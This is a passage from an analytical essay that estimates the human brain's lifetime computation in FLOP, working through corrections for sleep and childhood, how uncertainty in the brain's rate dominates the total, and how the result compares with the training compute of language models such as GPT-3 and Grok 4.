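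It is also unclear whether surplus synapses should count in full. According to one long-standing theory, the brain makes too many connections, and its activity then determines which ones remain. A simulation of that process would have to include the connections that are later lost, because they can't be identified beforehand. But a synapse that is about to disappear may be weak or rarely used, and counting it in full would then overstate its computation. Petanjek and colleagues remark that it may seem paradoxical for people to lose synapses during the years when they learn the most. This loss shows that the number of synapses doesn't measure how much someone knows.

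### How much fuel does a child's brain use?

Glucose use provides a second way to compare children with adults. Harry Chugani and colleagues published PET measurements of children's brains in 1987, and a later review, *A critical period of brain development* (1998), describes the pattern in such scans. Glucose use in the cortex rises from birth until about age four, when it is more than twice the adult rate. It stays there until about age 10, then declines gradually to the adult rate at 16 to 18.

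These rates are for a given amount of tissue, so a small brain with a high rate may still use less glucose than a large brain with a lower one. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined PET and MRI scans to calculate the whole brain's glucose use. At birth, this is equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting energy use in boys and 59.8% in girls. It peaks in childhood at 66.3% and 65.0%, at the age when children gain weight most slowly. *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (Northwestern University, 2014) reports the researchers' conclusion that humans evolved to grow slowly during these years to free up fuel for the brain.

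The brain's glucose use peaks at an average age of 5.2, at 167 grams per day for boys and 146 for girls. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) cites these figures from the 2014 paper and puts the peak at twice the adult amount.

The two sets of PET results probably aren't independent, because Chugani is an author of both and the 2014 calculation reused old scans. Science News' *A hungry brain slurps up a kid’s energy* reports that those scans came from 29 children whom doctors had suspected of having a brain disorder. PET uses a radioactive tracer, so researchers can't justify scanning healthy children purely for science. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* notes that few such measurements exist in healthy children.

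Aronoff and colleagues provide a partial check that needs no tracer. They used MRI to measure total blood flow to the brain in 82 healthy people aged 0 to 60. Blood flow, which closely follows glucose use, peaked at 5.6 years. They converted this peak to 143 grams of glucose per day, very close to the PET figure for girls. But the conversion relied on a 1980 study, and the children aged five or under were sedated or under anaesthetic, which can change blood flow. They also acknowledge that ultrasound measurements show a much smaller rise in childhood. The evidence is therefore better for the timing of the peak than for its height.

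### Does more fuel mean more computation?

A five-year-old's brain may use twice as much glucose as an adult's, but it probably doesn't do twice as much computation. Signalling between neurons uses about 70% of the energy the brain gets from glucose, according to *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain*, and the rest goes to upkeep. Glucose also supplies carbon for making fats, amino acids and DNA. A growing brain needs more of these materials than an adult's, so it would take up more glucose even if its neurons signalled no more often.

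The brain's oxygen use rises much less in childhood than its glucose use. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* puts a six-year-old's rate of oxygen use at only 25% above a young adult's. Aronoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the childhood peak may be as much as 30% lower for oxygen than for glucose, so if glucose use peaked at twice the adult rate, oxygen use could peak at only 1.4 times. The two rates should rise together if children's brains burned all their glucose with oxygen, as adults' brains mostly do.

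One explanation is that children use some of their glucose without oxygen, to build tissue or to get energy quickly. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* disputes this, using a recalculated ratio of oxygen to glucose use and levels of lactate, which the brain produces when it breaks down glucose without oxygen. If the paper is right, at least one of the two childhood rates must be wrong, and it may well be the glucose rate, which comes from so few scans. If the paper is wrong, oxygen use is still the better guide to signalling, because burning glucose with oxygen releases about 15 times as much usable energy as breaking it down without oxygen. Either way, the increase in oxygen use is probably closer to the increase in computation.

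Karbowski's findings offer limited support for using glucose. He compared synapse density with glucose use in rats, cats, monkeys and humans, and found that the energy per synapse stayed roughly the same from birth to adulthood in each species and region, so a brain that used twice as much glucose would have about twice as many synapses. But he had only seven to nine data points for each human region, so he could easily have missed a real trend. The main exception also falls in the years that matter here, between the ages of three and a half and about 12 to 15, when energy per synapse in the human visual and temporal cortex rose to two or three times its usual level.

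The gap between energy use and synapse count is clearest at age 12, when the cortex uses 64% more glucose than an adult's but has only 13% more synapses, averaged over Karbowski's three regions. He suggests that the extra energy may go into the growth of the cortex, which reaches its greatest volume and thickness at around the same time. The brain rate isn't meant to include the energy used to build tissue.

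Even an accurate measure of signalling energy could give a misleading count, because the energy used per signal varies. Karbowski fitted a model of brain energy use to his data and found that regions with stronger synaptic signalling had lower average firing rates. The same energy could therefore support a few strong signals or many weak ones.

The brain rate is meant to be enough to match a brain's performance, and a five-year-old performs worse than an adult on most tasks. Matching what the child can do from day to day might therefore take less computation than matching an adult, even though the child's brain burns more glucose. The extra glucose use should raise the total only if it helps the child learn. The theory about pruning makes that plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the extra use contributes to learning.

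### What does the total come to?

Both corrections fit into one sum. For each range of ages, multiply the number of years by the brain's rate relative to an adult's, and then by the share of the time that counts:

Total = brain rate × Σ [years × relative rate × (waking share + sleep weight × sleeping share)]

with the years converted to seconds. The waking shares come from the sleep figures at the start of this section. For the relative rates, the table below uses one version based on glucose and another based on oxygen, both for the whole brain.

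| Age | Relative rate from glucose | Relative rate from oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1–3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3–10 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 10–17 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 17–32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These values are rough. In Karbowski's data, a newborn's cortex uses about half as much glucose per unit of tissue as an adult's, and reaches the adult rate at about one year. The brain is also much smaller than an adult's during the first year, hence the 0.4. The glucose rate for ages 3 to 10 is the peak rate applied to all seven years, so it is on the high side, and the rate for 10 to 17 is an average over the decline. The oxygen column is mostly extrapolated from the 25% excess at age six.

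To see how the sum works, take ages 3 to 10 with the glucose rate and a sleep weight of 0.5. A child of that age is awake for 56% of the time and asleep for 44%, so the seven years contribute

7 × 2.0 × (0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.4375) = 10.9

years of waking adult brain activity. With an adult rate they would contribute only 5.5. Adding the other age ranges gives 33.8 years, and multiplying by 3.156 × 10^7 seconds per year and by 10^15 FLOP/s gives 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The next table gives the totals for other choices, including the sleep weight of 0.75 that the energy measurements suggest.

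| Brain rate in childhood | Sleep weight 0 | Sleep weight 0.5 | Sleep weight 0.75 | Sleep weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an adult's | 6.2 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Based on oxygen | 6.5 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Based on glucose | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

The top right entry is the standard calculation. Discounting sleep lowers the total and allowing for childhood raises it, so making only one correction will usually give a less accurate total than making neither. The two corrections cancel at a sleep weight of about 0.4 with the glucose rates and about 0.87 with the oxygen rates. At a sleep weight of 0.75, the total is between 10% below the standard figure and 19% above it, depending on the childhood rate. The largest entry in the table is only 2.2 times the smallest, a difference of a third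 of an OOM.

Other details that the sum leaves out would change it even less. Petanjek and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex keeps losing spines until about age 30, while the table assumes an adult rate from 17. If the whole brain ran 20% above the adult rate from 17 to 30, this would add 2.6 adult years, or 8% of the standard total, even counting sleep in full. That 20% is probably too high, because other regions finish pruning earlier. Errors in the first year of life hardly matter, since a baby's brain contributes less than half an adult year.

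The childhood correction raises the total more when the count stops at a younger age. Carey counts 18 years, and during most of them the brain uses more fuel than an adult's. With the glucose rates and a sleep weight of 0.75, the total at 18 rises from 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP to 7.9 × 10^23, or 39%, compared with 19% at age 32. The total at 32 is then 1.5 times the total at 18, compared with 1.8 times with a constant rate, so the choice of stopping age matters a little less.

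## How uncertain is the total?

Carlsmith's range for the brain's rate of computation, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a billion seconds. The range is that wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to reproduce the effect of one signal between neurons. The age at which the count stops, sleep and brain growth are also uncertain, but they hardly widen the range because of how uncertainties combine in a product.

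### How does uncertainty pass through a product?

With the corrections for sleep and childhood, the lifetime total is a product of four quantities:

Total = brain rate × seconds to the stopping age × sleep factor × childhood factor

The sleep factor is the share of the seconds left after discounting sleep. The childhood factor allows for a child's brain computing more than an adult's. The total is the product of four factors, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. One order of magnitude (OOM) is a step of 1 in the base-10 logarithm, so OOMs are the natural unit for adding the uncertainties.

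A standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically lies from its average, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the four quantities are independent, meaning that learning one of them gives no information about the others, the variances of their logarithms add:

SD of total = √(SD₁² + SD₂² + SD₃² + SD₄²)

Standard deviations therefore combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, with the total as the hypotenuse. If the main source of uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, the total is about 1.005, only half a per cent more than the main source alone.

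The formula needs standard deviations, but the literature mostly gives ranges. To convert them, we assume that each quantity is log-normally distributed, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that each range is a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The range for the brain rate is four OOM wide, which gives a standard deviation of 4/3.29, or 1.22 OOM. Carlsmith's own odds, discussed below, don't support the 90% assumption.

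The other three ranges are generous. The stopping age runs from 18 to 60. The sleep factor runs from 0.6, which excludes sleep, to 1, which counts it in full. The childhood factor runs from 1 to 2, although even using the glucose measurements raised the 32-year total by only about 30%.

| Choice | Range | Width (OOM) | Standard deviation (OOM) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain rate | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 4.00 | 1.22 | 97.5% |
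| Stopping age | 18 to 60 years | 0.52 | 0.16 | 1.7% |
| Childhood factor | 1 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.6% |
| Sleep factor | 0.6 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.05 | 1.23 | |

The three smaller uncertainties together raise the standard deviation from 1.22 to 1.23. Multiplying the midpoints of the four ranges on a logarithmic scale (10^15 FLOP/s, 33 years, 0.77 and 1.41) gives a median total of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

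### Why do sleep and age matter so little?

Moving the stopping age from 18 to 60 more than triples the total, but the estimate of the brain's computation rate could be 100 times too high or too low. Knowing the stopping age, the sleep factor and the childhood factor exactly would narrow the total's 90% interval only from 4.05 to 4.00 orders of magnitude.

Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives a wider range of 3.4 × 10^21 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or about five OOM. This is a common way to combine ranges, but it exaggerates the uncertainty unless the four errors always go in the same direction. If they did, the standard deviation would be 1.53 OOM instead of 1.23, and the brain rate would still account for most of it.

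The factors aren't perfectly independent, because the childhood correction shrinks as the stopping age rises. This partly offsets the effect of a later stopping age and makes the total slightly less uncertain.

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the brain rate. The other choices have a combined standard deviation of about 0.2 OOM. The 90% interval for the brain rate would have to narrow from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 4.4 before the other choices contributed as much uncertainty.

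Sleep and age do matter when comparing two totals that use the same brain rate. The total at age 32 is 1.8 times the total at 18 whether the brain rate is 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s, because the rate cancels out. We can therefore work out whether a surgeon's training takes more computation than a school leaver's without knowing the brain rate.

### Does the range really hold 90% of the probability?

The interval above depends on the assumption that the brain rate has a 90% chance of lying between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the estimates in that range plausible but never gives the range a 90% chance, and the odds in his appendix are spread much more widely. The table shows those odds with the corresponding lifetime totals over a billion seconds.

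| Brain rate (FLOP/s) | Carlsmith's odds | Lifetime total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% | Below 10^22 |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% | 10^22 to 10^24 |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% | 10^26 to 10^30 |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% | Above 10^30 |

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s has only a 60% probability. A log-normal distribution centred on 10^15 with 60% of its probability in that range has a standard deviation of 2.38 orders of magnitude, nearly twice the earlier figure. Its 90% interval for the lifetime total runs from about 10^20 to 10^28 FLOP. Adding the uncertainty about age, sleep and childhood raises the standard deviation by less than 0.01.

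Even that curve doesn't capture how lopsided the odds are. Carlsmith puts 25% of the probability above the range and 15% below it. His odds imply a 5% chance that the total exceeds 10^30 FLOP, a million times the standard figure.

These odds apply to models with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that doing the brain's tasks doesn't require modelling every neuron and synapse. A program that did those tasks in a different way might need much less computation, so the odds probably overstate the chance of a very high brain rate.

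The narrower distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.22 OOM, errs the other way because it gives a brain rate above 10^21 FLOP/s a chance of less than one in a million. Carlsmith says only that the chance is below 10%, even when the program can use any method. A standard deviation between 1.2 and 2.4 OOM seems to describe his beliefs fairly, though his report doesn't determine a single value.

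There are also reasons to be wary of his odds. He is a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. His impression was that many of them started from a default, with some assuming a simple model of a neuron until shown evidence that it needed more detail, and others assuming the full biological complexity until shown evidence that it could safely be simplified. With so little evidence either way, an expert's estimate depends largely on which default they start from.

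Other published estimates of the brain's rate of computation don't narrow the range much. Carlsmith lists nine from 1989 to 2017, which all multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate, and sometimes by a further factor for the size of each signal. They run from about 10^12 to 10^17, in various units of computation. They justify less confidence than nine independent measurements would, because an error in the shared method would affect all of them.

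### How far apart are the median and the mean?

The true value is equally likely to lie above or below the median. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The two are almost the same for a person's height, but they can be very different for a quantity uncertain by factors of ten.

Suppose the brain's rate were equally likely to be 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^15. The ordinary average is 5 × 10^16, 50 times higher, because nearly all of it comes from the high value.

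For a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of s OOM, the relation is

mean = median × 10^(1.15 s²)

When s is 1.22, the exponent is 1.70 and the mean is again about 50 times the median. The same beliefs then give a median lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP and a mean, or expected value, of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who quotes the mean without saying so will seem to disagree with Cotra by a factor of 50, even if the two agree completely about the brain.

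The mean is also a poor estimate of the likely total, because this distribution gives a 92% chance that the true total is below it. Half of the mean comes from brain rates above 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which have about a 1 in 400 chance of being right. If the distribution covered only rates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the mean would fall to about seven times the median.

This sensitivity is extreme in the wider distribution. At 2.38 OOM, the mean is about 3 million times the median, and nearly all of it comes from brain rates that are probably physically impossible. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Carlsmith calculates that if each FLOP in a simulation replaces at least one such erasure, the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s' worth of work. He thinks a higher requirement is unlikely, though he doesn't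 consider the argument airtight. Capping the distribution at that limit cuts the mean to about 15,000 times the median and barely changes the median itself.

Carey avoided the problem by using a median. The highest of his brain rates, 10^25 FLOP/s, would have dominated an average.

Most forecasting questions can't be answered with the median or mean alone. Judging whether a certain amount of computation would cover a human lifetime requires the probability that the total is below that amount. For 10^25 FLOP, this probability is 79% if the standard deviation is 1.22 OOM and 66% if it is 2.38 OOM. These probabilities are fairly similar, even though the means of the two distributions differ by a factor of more than 60,000.

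### What could measurement settle?

Some of the uncertainty in the brain rate comes from quantities that better instruments could measure more precisely, such as the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) and how often a typical synapse receives a signal (0.1 to 2 times per second). If both ranges are independent 90% intervals, their standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.40 OOM, which combine to 0.50. Measuring both quantities perfectly would reduce the standard deviation of the brain rate only from 1.22 to 1.11 OOM.

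Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much detail a model of a neuron needs, and experiments could help reduce it too. Carlsmith suggests, for example, simulating a simple animal such as the nematode worm *C. elegans* closely enough to reproduce its behaviour and nervous system activity, then seeing how far the simulation can be simplified before it fails. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

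More data alone may not resolve the uncertainty. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed interesting patterns but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processed information. Neuroscientists have far less access to a brain. They also don't know what task most of its circuits perform, so it is hard to tell whether a simplified model leaves out anything important.

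### What can't a probability distribution represent?

Even a complete description of the brain would not settle what "the FLOP of a brain" means. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. Measuring the steel more carefully won't answer that question until someone decides what the bricks are for.

Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "brain rate" into four groups. It could be the computation required to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a program that works in a brain-like way, or by a program that human engineers could plausibly find. Or it could rest on some other analogy with a computer, such as the number of operations per second that the brain itself performs. These definitions can give very different values for the same brain. For example, a program that nobody could ever discover might do everything a person does with very little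 computation. It would set the figure under the first definition but be irrelevant to the third.

The brain-like definition is hard to make precise. Carlsmith imagines a program that divides its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, but within each half works as efficiently as possible and in a way completely unlike a brain. Whether that one resemblance is enough is a judgment call. At the other extreme, a simulation could follow individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation roadmap gave figures from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. Over a billion seconds, those rates add up to 10^24 and 10^52 FLOP.

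A probability distribution can represent uncertainty about a fixed question, such as how much computation per second a model with a unit for every neuron needs to do what a person does. It can't represent the spread from 10^24 to 10^52 in the same way, because the two ends are estimates for different questions and both could be correct. Their average would not be an estimate for either question. It is more informative to choose one definition and give a distribution for it, with a separate distribution for any other definition that might matter.

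A forecaster can legitimately put probabilities on definitions of the brain rate only when unsure which one best predicts the computation needed to train an AI. The result is a distribution over training compute, which is a fixed quantity. The probabilities express beliefs about how well each definition predicts that quantity, not about the brain.

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Carlsmith gave his odds for one kind of model for this reason, but he admits that the requirement that each unit play a "roughly similar" role is imprecise. Part of the 5% probability he gives to rates above 10^21 FLOP/s covers the possibility that his conditions, properly understood, require a very large amount of computation. He says this feels more like uncertainty about the concepts than about the answer.

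### Why are published ranges narrower?

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, an online post that condenses Cotra's 2020 report, gives 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP for a human lifetime. That range spans two orders of magnitude, half as many as the plain range at the start of this section.

Most of the difference comes from the brain rate. The post attributes a range of roughly 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s to Carlsmith, but the range he calls plausible is 10^13 to 10^17, an order of magnitude wider at each end. The post then multiplies by a fixed 10^9 seconds, which it describes as a 30-year life, so age and sleep add nothing to the width. Fixing the seconds is harmless, for the reasons above, but narrowing the brain rate understates the uncertainty. If 10^13 to 10^17 is a 90% interval, the chance that the rate falls between 10^14 and 10^16 is about 59%. Under Carlsmith's own probabilities,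 the chance is only about 30%, assuming the probability in each of his two middle bands is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

The post presents scenarios for readers to judge and doesn't assign a probability to its range. Its author considers this more useful for setting upper bounds on when human-level AI could arrive. The post also shows ranges for algorithms 100 times more or less efficient than the brain, which extend the total span to 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. Some of the uncertainty that Carlsmith includes in the brain rate may therefore appear in these ranges as uncertainty about algorithms. In a comment, the author puts the uncertainty in the lifetime estimate at about one order of magnitude.

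Another commenter thought 10^13 FLOP/s was a better guess for human-level AI, judging by what the GPT models could already do with far less. This would give 10^22 FLOP over a billion seconds, which is outside the published range for a human lifetime but at the edge of the wider range.

By the calculation above, Cotra understates the standard deviation by less than 0.02 OOM when she treats the number of seconds as fixed. The adjustment factor she then applies has a much larger standard deviation, about 5 OOM.

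Carey's totals, by contrast, span about 11.5 OOM. It would be a mistake to treat that range as a 90% interval, which would give a standard deviation of 3.5 OOM, because his lowest and highest brain rates are estimates of different quantities.

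## Can the brain's total be compared with a training run's?

We can estimate a language model's training compute fairly closely from its size and the amount of text it learned from, but we can't estimate a brain's lifetime computation as closely. By published estimates, the largest known training run used about 500 times the brain's standard lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP. That ratio is of limited meaning because the two totals count different kinds of work in several ways.

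### How do people count a training run's FLOP?

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the ones before it. To make a prediction, it multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. This is the forward pass, and it takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Adding the two gives the usual formula:

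Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, uses this formula for dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. If the model goes through the data twice, the tokens count twice. The 6 is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives ratios of backward to forward arithmetic from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the type of layer and on how many examples the chips process together, so the multiplier could be anything from 4 to 8.

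Many newer models are not dense. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and only those belong in the formula. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), by the DatologyAI team, describes a model called Trinity Large that has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. It learned from 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about

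6 × 1.3 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is slightly more than one lifetime total. Someone who used all 400 billion parameters by mistake would get 31 times as much.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30–50% in large runs, because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another. In its worked example, training the image generator ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of V100 time. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch prefers the formula based on parameters and tokens when a developer has published enough to use it, because utilisation is usually a guess.

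### How many lifetimes do real runs take?

GPT-3 is an easy case, because OpenAI published its size. It has 1.75 × 10^11 parameters and learned from about 3 × 10^11 tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a third of the standard lifetime total, or what the standard calculation gives a child by the age of ten.

Developers now publish much less about their largest models, so the recent figures are mostly outside estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have taken more, since the list includes only runs that someone can estimate. One informal guess for the largest models of 2026 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but it is unclear even which models that figure applies to.

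The next table compares five training runs with the lifetime total. The figures for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 come from Epoch AI. The last column uses a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Main basis of the estimate | Lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP | Lifetimes across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens | 0.3 | 0.003 to 32 |
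| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time | 21 | 0.2 to 2,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | 38 | 0.4 to 3,800 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements | 460 | 4.6 to 46,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Grok 3 | 500 | 5 to 50,000 |

Only the two Grok models' training compute exceeds the lifetime total throughout that range. The chance that the lifetime total is below Grok 4's training compute is about 99% under the narrower distribution for the brain rate (standard deviation 1.22 OOM) and about 87% under the wider one (2.38 OOM).

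Training compute has grown so fast that even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing rate changes the date when training runs pass the brain's lifetime total by only a few years. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training compute takes 5.7 years to grow from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

The estimates for the runs also have errors, though mostly smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but warns that the public statements behind this figure are often vague. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 30–50% utilisation, the training would have used 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than the headline figure, which would require 56% utilisation.

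The estimated total could be lower still because of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out attempts at a problem and learns from how well they score. Writing one token after another leaves much of a chip idle, so the chip may perform only a fifth as many FLOP per hour as it does when learning from text. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours were used for reinforcement learning and the rest ran at 50% utilisation, the total would be about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still 270 lifetimes of brain computation.

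### Do the two totals count the same work?

One difference is numerical precision. A chip can multiply numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits is faster and needs less circuitry. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit one as one FLOP each. Jacob Cannell, who has published a comparison of brains and neural networks, puts the precision of a synapse at about 5 bits. The circuitry for a multiplication grows very roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication takes about ten times as much as a 5-bit one. If 5 bits are enough to match a brain, each of Grok 4's FLOP was probably more work than the task needed, and 500 lifetimes is an underestimate.

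Learning also takes up a different share of each total. Two-thirds of the FLOP in the formula for language models go into the backward pass, which a model needs only for learning. A brain has no obvious equivalent, because it learns while it acts, by changing the same synapses that carry its signals. Carlsmith's brain rate includes an allowance for learning, so it makes sense to compare the lifetime total with all of a run's FLOP and not just the forward passes. But he was very unsure of that allowance. If 10^15 FLOP/s covered only signalling, and learning took another 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the same ratio as in a language model, the lifetime total would triple and Grok 4's training run would equal about 170 lifetimes.

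A brain also does much that a language model doesn't, such as keeping the body breathing and upright and processing what the eyes see. Cannell assigns about a tenth of the brain to language. If only that tenth counted, the lifetime total would fall to 10^23 FLOP. Training GPT-3 would then have taken three lifetimes of computation, and training Grok 4 would have taken 5,000. Counting only that tenth probably excludes too much, because people don't learn language with their language areas alone. They need the hippocampus to remember what they have heard, and a child learns what "cup" means partly by picking one up.

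The brain's lifetime total includes 10^15 FLOP for every second a 30-year-old spends driving to work, though they may have learned nothing from driving for years. A training run's total, by contrast, excludes the FLOP that the finished model uses to answer people's questions.

Neither total includes failed attempts. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure of their method before they pay for a long run. If xAI's experiments took ten times as much compute as the final run, they would add 5,000 lifetimes to Grok 4's total. The real figure is hard to estimate because companies spend on research months before they release the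 resulting model, so Epoch AI matches a company's spending in one period with the models it released a quarter later.

The lifetime total similarly leaves out evolution's long search for a workable brain. A child inherits the result of that search, much as a final training run uses a method that earlier experiments settled. So the final run alone is a closer match for one upbringing than the final run and its experiments together. A developer without a working method should expect to need compute for the experiments as well.

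The energy used by a brain and a training run can be compared without defining a brain's FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling. A brain running on 20 watts for a billion seconds uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours, so the run used as much energy as 55,000 brains over 32 years. This ratio is about 110 times larger than the ratio of FLOP. If the standard brain rate is right, the brain does more computation per joule than the chips do. That difference affects electricity costs, but it doesn't show how much computation learning takes.

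### Does it matter that a brain learns in sequence?

A lifetime total doesn't show how much of the computation happened in sequence and how much in parallel. The standard total of 10^24 FLOP describes one brain running for 32 years. A thousand newborns' brains would perform the same number of operations in 12 days, but together those infants couldn't do the work of one adult.

A training run is much more like the thousand brains. The developer gives copies of the same model different pieces of text, averages the changes computed from each piece, and applies the average to every copy before the next step. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, at about three million per step, so its training took only about 100,000 steps. If 100,000 chips had worked on Grok 4 at once, its 246 million chip-hours would have taken 102 days. To reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips together would have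 had to compute as fast as 56,000 brains.

In 2021 Steven Byrnes considered a future in which transformative AI needs a learning algorithm like the brain's and unlike those of today's networks. He asked whether engineers could also divide the training of such an algorithm among many chips. AlphaStar's training took 14 days and 10^23 FLOP, so ten times as much computation should take about 140 days on similar hardware, roughly 80 times as fast as a person grows up. This estimate holds only if engineers can divide brain-like learning among chips as easily as they divided AlphaStar's.

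Byrnes saw two possible obstacles. The first was communication between chips. A comparison by AI Impacts implied that the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite pass messages fast enough to simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes thought this too pessimistic, because most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips simulated a brain together, each would handle a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals would stay on one chip. He estimated that the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than AI Impacts had assumed, though he added that he was no expert on parallel computing.

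The other obstacle was experience, which Byrnes and a reader discussed in the comments. The reader argued that the speed of any one copy hardly matters. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, finished training within hours because huge numbers of copies played at a moderate pace. Byrnes restated the point as a question about ten identical copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking show or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Can the developer then combine what they learned into one model that is as good as if it had done all ten things in turn?

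In his post, Byrnes had taken the most cautious answer, which he attributed to an imaginary biologist, that the brain's way of learning doesn't allow copies to learn separately and then merge. The commenter replied that biology provides no evidence either way. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, so evolution had no reason to favour a way of learning that permits it, but the brain's might permit it anyway. The commenter also pointed out that each experience gives only a noisy indication of what to change, so averaging over more experiences should help.

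Byrnes agreed, and said he hadn't believed the biologist's answer either. He still wanted to know how much time parallel learning could save. Thirty years of experience might take only 15 years, or two, but some of it has to come in order, because people need to learn multiplication before advanced algebra. That seems right, and we can't use today's networks to work out the time saved, because Byrnes was assuming a different kind of algorithm.

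Running more copies in parallel can also increase the FLOP, because past a certain number of examples per step, extra examples only refine an average gradient that is already accurate enough. The commenter mentioned an image classifier that Geiping and colleagues trained in 2021 with 3,000 steps instead of the usual 117,000. Each of the 3,000 steps used the whole data set, so the method did not necessarily reduce the total arithmetic. Training a brain-like machine in a few months might therefore take more than 10^24 FLOP even if its algorithm were exactly as efficient as a person's.

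### Can brains and networks share one scale?

In 2022, Cannell put brains and networks in a single ranking. He argued that the abilities of the best systems depend mainly on their net training compute, which is the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps. For an animal, he multiplied the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the time it takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds:

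10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^17 operations

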